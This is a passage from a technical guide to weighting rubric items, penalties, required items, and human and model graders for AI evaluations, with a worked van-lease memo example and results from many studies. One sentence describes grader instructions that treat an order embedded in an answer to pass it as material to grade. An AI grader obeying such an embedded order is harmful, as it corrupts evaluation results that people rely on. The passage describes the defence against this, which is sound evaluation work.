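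| Wrong recommendation, everything else right | 12/20 = 0.60 | 17/25 = 0.68 |
| Empty page | 2/20 = 0.10 | 7/25 = 0.28 |
| No positive item met, invented fact | −5/20 = −0.25 | 0/25 = 0.00 |

The empty page earns 2 points under either rule because it fits on one page, and 5 more under the second rule because it contains nothing invented.

Within one task, the two conventions always rank responses in the same order, because one score is a rescaled version of the other. For this rubric, S′ = (20S + 5)/25. The order can change when an evaluator averages over tasks with different amounts of penalty. Suppose system X scores 0.80 on the van task and 0.50 on a task without penalties, while system Y scores 0.60 and 0.68. With subtraction, X has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.64. With credit for avoidance, the same responses score 0.84 and 0.68 on the van task, and Y has the higher average, 0.68 to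 0.67.

Awarding points for avoiding errors keeps every score between 0 and 1 without clipping, but it also gives points to an empty page, as do items that check that something is absent. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that an agent that returned the input file unchanged in MBABench-2.0 would generally score around 50%, because many items concern structure and format. They multiply the weight of nine items by 0.35 because an agent can largely meet these by keeping what the file already contains. Whichever convention an evaluator uses, publishing the score of an empty or unchanged submission helps readers interpret the other scores.

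A third option is to keep errors out of the total. Yu and colleagues calculate one score for how much of the reference answer a response covers and another for how much of it the response contradicts, using the same weights for both. A memo that omits the purchase cost and one that wrongly puts it at $35,000 both fail B2, but only the second, which could mislead the owner, would also raise the contradiction score.

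A yes-or-no penalty also applies only once. A memo with five invented facts loses the same 5 points as a memo with one, unless the rubric has another item for repeated or more serious inventions.

### Trees, budgets and items that don't apply

Splitting a requirement can accidentally change its importance. If the writer had given 3 points to "gives both costs" and then split it into two items worth 3 points each, the total for costs would have doubled to 6 points even though nobody had decided that they matter more.

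PaperBench weights each requirement against its siblings, the other requirements under the same heading. A leaf, which is a requirement with nothing below it, scores 0 or 1. Each heading gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the top heading's score is the final score. A leaf's share of the total is therefore its share of the weight among its siblings, multiplied by the same share for each heading above it. Splitting a leaf into smaller requirements doesn't change how much its branch counts toward the total. The weights reflect each requirement's importance, which may differ from its difficulty.

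A tree moves the problem to the higher levels. Suppose the van rubric had three headings of equal weight: recommendation, reasons (B1, B2 and C, equally weighted) and form (D). Each reason would be worth a ninth of the score. Fitting on one page would be worth a third, as much as the recommendation and three times as much as a correct cost. Anyone who weights a tree should multiply the shares down to the individual criteria and check the result.

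MBABench-2.0 uses a simpler version with two levels. Each of its 12 categories has a fixed share of the score, and each item in a category gets part of that share in proportion to its weight. Accuracy has three items and gets 19% of the score, while formatting has 36 items and gets 9.5%. If every item counted equally, formatting would make up 28% of the score and accuracy 2%.

The fixed shares also help with items that don't apply to every task. Suppose the writer reuses the van rubric for a lease with no mileage limit. Item C no longer makes sense, and the memo that recommends buying but gets everything else right could receive three different scores:

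- 12/20 = 0.60 if C counts as met
- 8/20 = 0.40 if C counts as unmet
- 8/16 = 0.50 if the evaluator removes C and its weight

Removing the item is usually best, since it neither rewards nor punishes the memo for something nobody could do. But removal increases the weight of the remaining items. In MBABench-2.0, only items in the same category gain weight. An item requiring a single date to drive the whole model is normally worth 2.94% of the score. When another item in its category doesn't apply, it rises to 3.21%, and the category still carries 7%. The author of each task decides which items apply before any agent attempts it. Otherwise, a grader could excuse an omission by declaring the item irrelevant.

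HealthBench and LIFESEARCH calculate the overall benchmark score by averaging the task scores, so each task counts equally. Pooling the points from all tasks would give more influence to tasks with longer or more heavily weighted rubrics, which may simply be the ones whose rubric writers wrote more.

### Required items and the price of one failure

Points from other items should not make up for some failures. If the firm has no use for a memo that recommends the wrong option, the rubric writer can make A a required item. A strict rule sets the score to zero when the memo fails A, and a milder rule caps it, for example at 0.40. The memo that recommends buying would then get 0 or 0.40 instead of 0.60, and the memo with the invented fact would keep its 0.60.

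Under the strict rule, every memo with the wrong recommendation gets zero, so a developer can't tell from the score whether the reasoning is improving. A single wrong verdict on A also changes the whole score. Required items are therefore best kept for failures that make the work useless or dangerous, and they need an especially reliable check.

Poeltl and colleagues report both a weighted score and a pass rate. A spreadsheet passes if it answers all of a task's questions correctly and fails at most one item at the top level of importance, two at the second, three at the third and two at the lowest. They allow these failures partly because their grader makes mistakes. The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks, though an agent using Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model at its highest effort setting averaged 90.1 out of 100.

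The gap is possible because correct results are required for a pass but account for only 10.36% of the weighted score, so a spreadsheet with wrong answers can still get almost 90%. The pass rule can also reject work whose answers are all correct. On one task, a single agent got all 130 answers right but did not pass, because its spreadsheet model broke when key inputs changed and therefore failed two top-level items.

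Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose a measure of how cheap such failures are. Failure score retention is the share of the score that a response keeps after failing one core item and doing everything else right. A core item is one that most of a panel considers essential. Because core items have different weights, the measure takes the worst case, which is the core item that costs least to fail:

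FSR = the largest value, over all core items k, of 1 − |wₖ| / (sum of absolute weights)

Suppose a panel regards A, B1 and B2 as core. A response that fails only A scores 1 − 8/25 = 0.68, and one that fails only B1 or only B2 scores 1 − 3/25 = 0.88. The rubric's failure score retention is the higher of these, 0.88. This formula applies when the evaluator gives points for avoiding penalties. If the evaluator instead subtracts penalties and divides by 20, the scores are 0.60 and 0.85.

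Aich and colleagues calculated failure score retention for 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks. The average was 0.950, so a response could typically fail something essential and lose only about 5% of the score. This is partly due to the rubrics' length. In a rubric with equal weights and at least one core item, failure score retention is 1 − 1/n for n items, which is 0.95 for 20 items. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the writer chose poor weights, but it does show that a response can fail an essential item and still score well when the score is only a sum. The writer should then consider making some of the essential items required.

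### The case for equal weights

Setting weights takes time and invites argument, but older research suggests that it often makes little difference. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies that predicted outcomes by adding up several measures. One study used test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's college to predict how a psychology department's faculty would later rate its graduate students. A sum with equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, compared with 0.38 for weights fitted to past data and applied to new students, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements. The fitted weights did worse than equal ones because they reflected chance patterns in a small sample.

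Three years earlier, Howard Wainer had argued mathematically in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that equal weights usually predict almost as well as the best possible ones. This requires that the measures share a common scale, that higher always means better, and that useless measures are left out. The argument is strongest when the measures tend to rise and fall together.

The van rubric, without its penalty, is an example. If its five positive items were uncorrelated and varied equally across many memos, scores with weights of 8, 3, 3, 4 and 2 would have a correlation of 0.89 with equally weighted scores. If each pair of items had a correlation of 0.3, because good writers tend to get several things right, the figure would rise to 0.96.

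Scores from two sets of weights can correlate highly across many memos and still differ in an important case. The memo with the right recommendation and an invented fact tied with the memo with the wrong recommendation under the chosen weights. If every positive item is instead worth 1 point and the penalty is −1, the first memo scores 3/5 = 0.60 and the second scores 4/5 = 0.80.

### Experiments with different weights

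Several experiments in 2026 held the items and verdicts fixed and changed only the weights. Yang and colleagues did this on six benchmarks, each of which supplies pairs of responses and records which one is better. They counted how often the better response had the higher rubric score, with half credit for a tie:

| Benchmark | Equal weights, % correct | Weights a model assigned directly, % correct | Weights from paired comparisons, % correct |
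|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat questions | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

Weights from paired comparisons beat equal weights on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Weights the model assigned directly helped very little and twice did slightly worse than equal ones. The gains may be somewhat overstated because Yang and colleagues chose two settings of their method separately for each benchmark, though they report that performance was stable for any ratio of at least 2.

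The choice of grader mattered more than the weights in some of these tests. On the RM-Bench questions, replacing the usual grader with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini lowered accuracy with equal weights from 74.0% to 66.8%. With that grader, the better weights added only half a percentage point.

Yang and colleagues also used the scores as rewards in training, then compared the trained models' answers with those of the same baseline model, adjusting for length. A small Qwen2.5 model won 16.7% of the time before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with weights from paired comparisons. The stronger Qwen3-4B won 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4% of the time. So modest differences in ranking accuracy can add up over a training run.

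Yu and colleagues got a result closer to what Dawes would have predicted. They took answers from ten language models, had GPT-4o rank them, and measured how well the weighted score reproduced the ranking. They then repeated the test on three datasets with equal and with random weights. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean identical orders:

| Dataset | Weights 3, 2 and 1 | Equal weights | Random weights |
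|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.526 |
| Meeting summaries | 0.582 | 0.592 | 0.546 |
| Questions about several documents | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.328 |

Yu and colleagues report "noticeable drops" without their weights, but equal weights lowered the result by at most 0.005 here and improved it on the meeting summaries. Even random weights lowered it by less than 0.04. The reference ranking is also a weak standard, because GPT-4o both produced it and applied the scoring points.

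*From Structure to Validity* compares a flat sum with a tree, again with identical items and verdicts. The flat sum picked the better response in 73.2% of pairs with one grader and 73.0% with another, while the tree did so in 72.6% and 71.3%. Giving less weight to items whose verdicts tend to coincide lowered the flat sum's result to 72.2% with the first grader and raised it to 73.3% with the second. The flat sum already weighted each item by an importance score from 1 to 5, assigned by a model. The experiment therefore suggests that a more elaborate calculation adds little to sensible weights, but it doesn't test whether equal weights would have done as well.

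Weights can also depend on how certain the grader is. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* describes a method in which the grader judges each item six times, with the question worded differently each time. An item gets a high weight if all six answers agree and the lowest weight if they split three to three. The method sets the scale using about 2,000 verdicts from other tasks where the correct answers are known. An item's weight is roughly the share of those verdicts that were at least as far from the correct answer as the new verdict would be if its majority answer were correct.

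The paper reports better accuracy than equal weights on five benchmarks. It also tests a simpler method that runs the grader several times with some randomness and weights each item by the share of votes. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 62.5% to 73.1% but lowered it on RM-Bench from 72.9% to 71.1%. Some of the gains from such methods may come from running the grader several times, which can improve the verdicts themselves, rather than from the weights.

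A grader's confidence is also a poor measure of a criterion's importance. A grader can be certain that a memo fits on one page but unsure whether it names the mileage limit as a risk. Weights based on confidence would then favour the page limit. These weights also vary with the response, so two memos could lose different numbers of points for the same failure.

Uneven grading can distort weights even when nobody has adjusted them. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that an item's effective weight is its stated weight times the difference between the average score the grader gives to responses that truly meet the item and the average it gives to those that don't. If a grader marks A as met for 90% of memos that recommend leasing and for 40% of those that don't, the difference is 0.5 and A's 8 points act like 4. If the grader never errs on B1,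 the difference is 1 and B1 keeps its full 3 points.

Fan and colleagues tried correcting the weights for this by using the true answers to give every item the same gap, but it didn't work well. With the grader's detailed numerical scores, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. With yes-or-no verdicts, it fell slightly on the first dataset and rose slightly on the second. Part of the reason is that the grader judges items with small gaps badly, and scaling those items up also scales up the grader's noise.

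### Why the results differ

If one response meets every item that another meets and at least one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. The choice of weights can change which response scores higher only when each meets an item that the other misses. Yu and colleagues selected responses that were far apart in GPT-4o's ranking, so the better ones probably did most things better. Yang and colleagues used pairs of responses, some from test sets chosen for their difficulty, where each response is more likely to have strengths the other lacks.

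Whether equal weights work well also depends on the items. Dawes and Wainer assumed a few sensible measures of similar importance. A rubric that includes one essential item, several matters of style and some near-duplicates is far from meeting that assumption. Equal weights also produce ties when the list is short. Without the penalty, the van rubric has only 6 possible totals if every item counts 1, but 19 with the chosen weights. Since Yang and colleagues gave half credit for ties, some of their gain may come from weights that broke ties in the right direction.

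Unequal weights help only if they put the items in roughly the right order, and experts' weights don't always do this. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the judgments of a language model, playing a panel of five experts, about which items were essential. Across the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the average rank correlation was 0.195. In 10 of them it was negative, meaning that less essential items tended to carry more weight. Some of the disagreement may be the model's error. Still, a writer who can't justify the order of the weights is safer using equal ones, after removing duplicate items and making the essential items required.

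Evaluators can check how much the weights affect the ranking by calculating the scores twice, once with the chosen weights and once with equal weights. The responses don't need to be graded again, because the verdicts stay the same. If the systems finish in the same order, evaluators don't need to debate whether C deserves 4 points or 3. If the order changes, they should read some of the responses that caused the change and decide which ones the user would prefer.

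## Applying the items: human graders and model graders

An item's weight has no effect until a person or a language model decides whether the memo meets the item. For both kinds of grader, the evaluator has to settle beforehand what the grader reads, how to handle doubtful cases and what to do when the grader gives no usable verdict.

### Grading by people

Human grading begins with a written guideline for cases the items leave open. For the van rubric, the guideline could accept "$24k" for B1 but not "roughly $25,000", and define a page as one side of letter paper. Two people then grade the same ten memos separately as a pilot. If they disagree about C on four of them, the evaluator rewrites C or the guideline before the real grading starts.

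In the main round, two graders mark each memo without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing which system wrote it. Hiding the weights also helps, because a grader who knows that A is worth 8 points may be reluctant to mark it unmet. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions in *HealthBench-Psych* when three clinicians picked out the HealthBench conversations that concern mental health. The clinicians reviewed the conversations in random order without seeing a language model's labels, and the set included 150 conversations that the model had rejected.

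A third person then settles the disagreements, or the two graders do so together. The evaluator should keep the original verdicts as well, since the settled ones don't show how often the graders differed.

Human grading is slow even when the responses are short. For *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had three research assistants each grade 48 answers to specialist biology questions. Each assistant took about four hours, or five minutes an answer, although some answers had more than 20 rubric items to check. At $60 an hour, the grading cost $240 per assistant.

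At the RAND pace, grading 1,000 responses with 30 items each would take a single grader 83 hours and cost $5,000. Double marking would raise the cost to $10,000, not counting the work of settling disagreements. Such costs limit how much people can check. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) uses human labels for only 24 of 100 banking tasks, the most its budget allowed, and those 24 tasks have 2,464 items. RuVerBench, the set of human verdicts in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), is about the same size, with 2,458 verdicts on research reports and on records of coding agents at work.

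### What a model grader reads and writes

When a model grades item E, a program sends it the firm's request, the memo, the wording of E and the fact sheet. Grading an agent's work requires more than this. In the banking tasks, the grader has to open spreadsheets and other files and inspect the systems the agent used, because the agent's closing message doesn't prove that a file contains what it should.

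*RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, gives a clear example of instructions for a grader. The grader must apply one item as written, add no requirements of its own, and judge what the answer does instead of what it claims to do. It must also treat any instructions inside the answer, such as an order to pass the answer, as material to grade.

The grader then writes a short reason, followed by the verdict. A language model produces text piece by piece, so the reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Rao and Callison-Burch also require a reason with every verdict, but they caution that the reason may be a rationalization and can't replace human review.

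The grader usually has to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. One field holds the reason and the other holds the verdict. The program then calculates the score from the verdicts, so the grader doesn't have to.

The wording of the instructions affects how accurately models grade. Tkachenko and colleagues gave four models two sets of grading instructions and compared the results with more than 3,400 expert verdicts. The models generally agreed with the experts more closely when they used the researchers' own instructions than when they used the set that came with the data.

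### HealthBench's instructions

HealthBench's grader instructions are among the most widely copied, and Flathers and colleagues reused them word for word. The grader receives the conversation and one item, then returns an explanation and a true-or-false field called "criteria_met".

A response must satisfy every demand in an item, but it doesn't need to mention every example listed after "such as" or "including". A response that mentions only bandages meets an item that requires medical supplies such as bandages and gauze. Graders don't always insist on every demand, as in the earlier case of the unexplained headache.

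For a penalty item, "met" means the fault is present. The instructions give the example of a user who asks whether smoking is healthy and an assistant who correctly says no. Li and colleagues reproduce the item as "fails to give the user accurate information". The information was accurate, so the right verdict is "not met" and the response loses no points. *MEDIC* (2024), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the same example alongside one about a positive item.

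This rule works only if the item's sign is right. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, identifies an original item that describes telling a user what to do while waiting for an ambulance. Its weight is −8, so a grader who follows the instructions correctly subtracts 8 points for good advice. In the rubric for another conversation, about leg cramps, two pieces of advice earn 9 and 10 points and omitting them loses the same amounts, so each omission counts twice.

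Other benchmarks give the grader more help with penalties. *LexRubric* (2026), which covers legal tasks, tells the grader whether each item is a penalty. It also warns that a penalty item may mention features of a good response only to explain the fault. *NPCBench* (2026), which covers the treatment of a throat cancer, requires the grader to identify the offending content before marking a penalty item as met, unless the item penalizes an omission.

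### Missing and unreadable verdicts

Sometimes the grader can't tell whether an item is met. If the van memo arrives as plain text, for example, nobody can know whether it fits on one page, so a grader limited to "met" and "not met" has to guess.

*Autorubric*, the grading software by Rao and Callison-Burch, adds a third verdict, "cannot assess", and offers four ways to score it. Suppose a memo meets A, B1, B2 and C and has no invented facts, but D is undecided. Skipping D gives 18/18 = 1.00, counting it as zero gives 18/20 = 0.90, and half credit gives 19/20 = 0.95. The fourth option gives the item its worst possible score, which for D also results in 0.90 but for an undecided penalty item would mean deducting the points.

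Skipping an item is fair when the grader lacks something it needs, as with the page length. It is a poor choice when the memo is unclear, because difficult items would then drop out of a vague memo's score. To prevent this, NPCBench has the grader mark a positive item as unmet if the response is vague or meets only part of the item.

A grader can also return something the program can't read, such as JSON with a missing bracket. When this happened, Flathers and colleagues' program searched the broken reply for the true-or-false value. If that failed, it retried a limited number of times, then left the verdict out and logged it. Counting such failures as "not met" would lower the work's score because of the grader's error.

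Empty responses need similar care. Flathers and colleagues requested a new response when the connection had failed, but graded deliberate refusals as they were. Claude Opus 5 refused in 10 of 610 conversations and scored near or below zero on those 10.

They also checked their whole grading program by repeating OpenAI's published evaluation of GPT-4.1 on the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations. They got 0.157, compared with the published 0.16. Anyone who rebuilds an existing grader can run a check like this before trusting new results.

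### One item at a time, or the whole rubric

Grading 1,000 responses against 30 items produces 30,000 verdicts. This takes 30,000 calls to the grading model if each call judges one item, or 1,000 if each call judges the whole rubric.

The difference in cost is smaller than the difference in the number of calls. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the instructions, task and response total 2,000 tokens, each item adds 30, and each verdict with its reason takes 60. Input costs $0.50 per million tokens and output costs $3. Many providers also discount text repeated from a recent call, and this example assumes a discount of 90%.

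| Items per call | Calls | Tokens read, millions | Cost | Cost with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 60.9 | $35.85 | $9.75 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 20.9 | $15.85 | $7.75 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 2.9 | $6.85 | $6.85 |

Measured costs fit this pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three model graders with one item per call and again with the whole rubric in one call. Grading one item per call cost about 1.8 times as much for two of the graders and 1.2 times as much for the third, whose prices varied between the runs.

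The choice of model usually affects cost far more than the number of items judged per call. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of grading 1,000 HealthBench responses at $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, judging one item per call, and $0.45 for Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, judging up to three. Opus used only about four times as many tokens, so most of the difference came from the price per token.

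Grading each item in a separate call is meant to keep one judgement from influencing the next. It also means that an unreadable reply loses one verdict instead of 30. RAND's experiment suggests that separate calls don't make every grader more accurate.

### RAND's five methods

Dev and colleagues compared five ways of getting a score from a model:

- **Whole rubric:** the grader reads the full rubric and returns a score in one call.
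- **Rewritten rubric:** a model first expands the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- **Item by item:** the grader gives each item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
- **Decomposed rubric:** a model splits a general rubric into smaller weighted criteria, and a program adjusts the weights using artificial examples.
- **Optimized prompt:** a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce errors on artificial examples.

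They tested these on 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, the 48 biology answers and 70 records of agents trying to order DNA. Experts had scored all of them. The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The measure is the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the errors were:

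| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Item by item | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Decomposed rubric | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Optimized prompt | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The simplest method was best or nearly best every time. Dev and colleagues suspect that rewriting the rubric added noise and that the optimized prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely.

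Only the biology and DNA tasks tested item-by-item grading, and there the result depended on the grader:

| Grader | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, item by item | DNA orders, whole rubric | DNA orders, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
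| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On the biology answers, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. On the DNA orders, they hurt all five. With so few responses, most of these differences are within the margin of error.

Error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower with newer or larger graders than with weaker ones, and both groups used the whole rubric. The report's main claim credits this reduction to the whole-rubric method, but the comparison measures the benefit of a better model.

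GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric also did at least as well as people without expertise. Its error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though only the difference on the essays was statistically significant. It graded the biology set in 16 seconds for $0.16. But each set had only three human graders.

The whole-rubric grader returned only a total, so the experiment does not answer the most important question about batching, which is whether one call that returns 30 separate verdicts is less accurate than 30 calls. Measuring only the total can also hide errors, because a wrongly awarded point can cancel a wrongly withheld one. Dev and colleagues tested no models that reason at length before answering, and the graders they used are now several generations old.

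Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison comes closer, because their whole-rubric graders did return a verdict for each item. Whether the items were batched didn't change any of their main conclusions about accuracy. For a capable grader, then, one call with separate verdicts is a reasonable starting point. With a small model or a long list, single-item calls are worth testing on a sample that people have graded.

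### Quoted evidence and locked rubrics

A grader can be required to quote the passage that supports its verdict. If it marks C as met and quotes "you may drive 12,000 miles a year", a program can confirm that the words are in the memo, but someone has to read them to see that they don't present the limit as a risk.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built such quotations into a method called RULERS. First, a model turns a human rubric into a checklist with rules for evidence. The method then locks the checklist so that every response is graded against the same wording. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which a program checks where possible. Finally, a formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale. This step, called calibration, corrects for grading that is generally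 too strict or too lenient.

The tests of RULERS covered essays, summaries, essays by learners of English, and short texts generated from data, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models as graders. Agreement with human scores was measured using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods did in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and grader.

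That comparison favours RULERS, since the other methods had no access to the 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues therefore also calibrated some of them, and removed parts of RULERS one at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Method | Essays | Summaries | Learner essays | Texts from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| One overall score, calibrated | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
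| RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| RULERS without locking | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| RULERS without quoted evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |

Calibration alone closed a third to just over half of the gap between a simple overall score and RULERS. RULERS kept a large advantage on both sets of essays. On the summaries, a calibrated version of the checklist method CheckEval reached 0.389, almost as high as RULERS.

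Removing the quotations lowered agreement on all four datasets, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. Given the statistical uncertainty, none of these drops is convincing alone. Quotations are better justified as a way to make verdicts easy to check than as a way to make them more accurate.

RULERS also stayed fairly stable when the researchers reordered or reworded the original rubric. But its items have three levels instead of two, so the experiment doesn't show how much locking or quotation helps with yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers didn't test newer graders, or how well the method works for evaluators who have no human scores to calibrate with. A quotation also can't show that something is missing from a response.

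### Worked examples and reference answers

Another option is to show the grader some responses with correct verdicts. On the chemistry answers mentioned earlier, Rao and Callison-Burch found that five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of the 819 verdicts but introduced 32 new errors. Their software balances examples of "met" and "not met" so that they don't bias the grader toward one verdict.

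They also tested three graders on CHARM-100, a set of invented chatbot conversations in which one of the six criteria is yes-or-no, and found that examples didn't help every grader. Removing the examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for a small Llama model.

A reference answer can supply facts that the grader doesn't know, but it can also lead the grader to mark down a response that takes a different but valid approach. RAND, RULERS and the decision-model study didn't test the same graders with and without a reference answer, so they don't show whether to include one. If the items already state the required facts, as B1 and B2 do, a fact sheet is probably enough, because a model memo would mostly add one writer's way of presenting them.

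### Repeated votes and several models

Asking the same grader three times and taking the majority verdict triples the cost and can help only where the answers vary. Tkachenko and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of items over eight runs, so a majority vote could change few of them. If the grader consistently misreads an item, the majority verdict will also be wrong.

In the CHARM-100 tests, repeated votes raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. The small Llama model gained 2.1 to 5.4 points but was still wrong most of the time. A panel of all three got 57.1% of judgements right, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it. Each setup ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

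A panel can still be useful for comparing systems made by different companies. Flathers and colleagues averaged the scores given by GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three graders ranked 20 systems in nearly the same order, but Gemini's scores averaged 0.077 above the overall mean and Claude's 0.045 below it. Averaging makes the result depend less on one company's grader, whether or not it makes the verdicts more accurate.

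### Classifiers and decision models

A classifier chooses between fixed answers without writing an explanation, so it can be small and fast. On the chemistry answers, an older language model called RoBERTa, trained on graded answers to the same questions, was right 86.8% of the time, more often than Gemini with worked examples. A trained classifier suits an exam with the same 27 items every year, but a benchmark with new items for every task seldom has enough graded responses to train one.

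*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple classifier that can grade new items. The researchers trained it on the internal signals of a small language model, which they left unchanged. When they used the classifier as the grader to train another model, that model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. A grader with more than four times as many parameters, which wrote out its verdicts, raised the score only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to grade. But the classifier learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, not from people's, so it may have learned GPT-4o's mistakes too.

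Companies now sell general classifiers of this kind as "decision models", which read a response and all its items in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models. The test used 5,003 human-labelled judgements in nine sets drawn from seven benchmarks. Two sets, the chemistry answers and HealthBench, had only yes-or-no items. The other seven mostly used rating scales and covered essays, dialogues and answers to questions.

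| Grader | Chemistry, % correct | HealthBench, % correct | Approximate cost of all nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0 | 77.1 | $0.06 |
| Decider | 80.3 | 75.4 | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8 | 70.4 | $1.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1 | 79.6 | $20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2 | 76.4 | $4 |

Each decision model had 27 comparisons, one with each language model on each set. Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four, and all four losses were on rating scales. Decider was significantly better in eight and significantly worse in five. Any differences in the other comparisons were too small or too uncertain to count. Jev finished all nine sets in 29 seconds, while the language models took between 14 and 105 minutes.

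To save money, a cheap grader that gives confidence scores could judge every item and pass only the doubtful ones to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this, and for most sets it matched the best language model at less than half the cost. But accuracy hardly improved. Even with the most favourable confidence threshold, starting with Jev and using the inexpensive models as backup never beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points.

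The reason is that the graders make the same mistakes. On the rating scales, Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 wrong answers that Jev was most confident about. The language models had given the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about 50.3% of the time. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Panels of graders didn't significantly beat the best single grader either.

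Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. Most of Jev's confident errors were on responses where the human raters had disagreed among themselves, and the graders did not always have the instructions the raters had used. The study also ran the language models with standard prompts and no worked examples, and it tested none of the companies' most powerful models. It is still unknown whether those models would catch the mistakes that the cheaper graders share.

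## Measuring whether the grader is right

To measure a grader's accuracy, an evaluator asks people to mark a sample of the same items and compares their verdicts with the grader's. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator counts agreement. A grader with "88% agreement" may be accurate, or it may miss almost half of the failures.

### One hundred verdicts and four measures

Suppose a model has graded a batch of van memos, and a person marks 100 of the same items without seeing the model's verdicts. For now, the person's verdicts count as correct.

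| | Person: met | Person: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Grader: unmet | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The grader gave false credit 8 times and missed credit 4 times. Four measures are in common use:

- Raw agreement is the share of identical verdicts, (76 + 12)/100 = 0.88.
- Cohen's kappa allows for chance. The grader marks 84% of items as met and the person marks 80%, so random marking at those rates would produce agreement on 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704 of the items. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704) = 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
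- Macro-F1 treats the two verdicts separately. The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of items that both marked as met, divided by the sum of the two totals for "met": 2 × 76/(84 + 80) = 0.93. For "unmet" it is 2 × 12/(16 + 20) = 0.67, and the average is 0.80.
- Balanced accuracy averages the grader's success on met items, 76/80 = 0.95, and on unmet items, 12/20 = 0.60. The result is 0.775.

Two other graders show why the choice matters. A strict one never gives false credit but misses credit 12 times, and a useless one marks everything as met:

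| Grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader above | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Strict grader | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
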